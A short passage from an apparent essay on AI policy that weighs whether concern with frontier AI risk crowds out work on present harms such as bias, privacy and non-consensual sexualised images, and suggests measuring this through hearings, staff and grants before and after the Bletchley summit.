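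The signs of this are ambiguous. The International AI Safety Report dropped its sections on bias and privacy in 2026, but left those subjects to other assessments. The EU postponed its requirements for hiring software while its rules for general-purpose models went ahead, but the delay was partly due to unfinished technical standards. The amendment that postponed the requirements also banned sexualised images made without consent, which are a present harm.

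Researchers could look for crowding out more directly by counting the hearings, regulators' staff and research grants devoted to each kind of risk before and after an event such as the Bletchley summit. They would also need to estimate what would have happened without the summit. If budgets for both kinds of risk were already growing, work on present harms could have received less money than it otherwise would have, even though its budget never fell.
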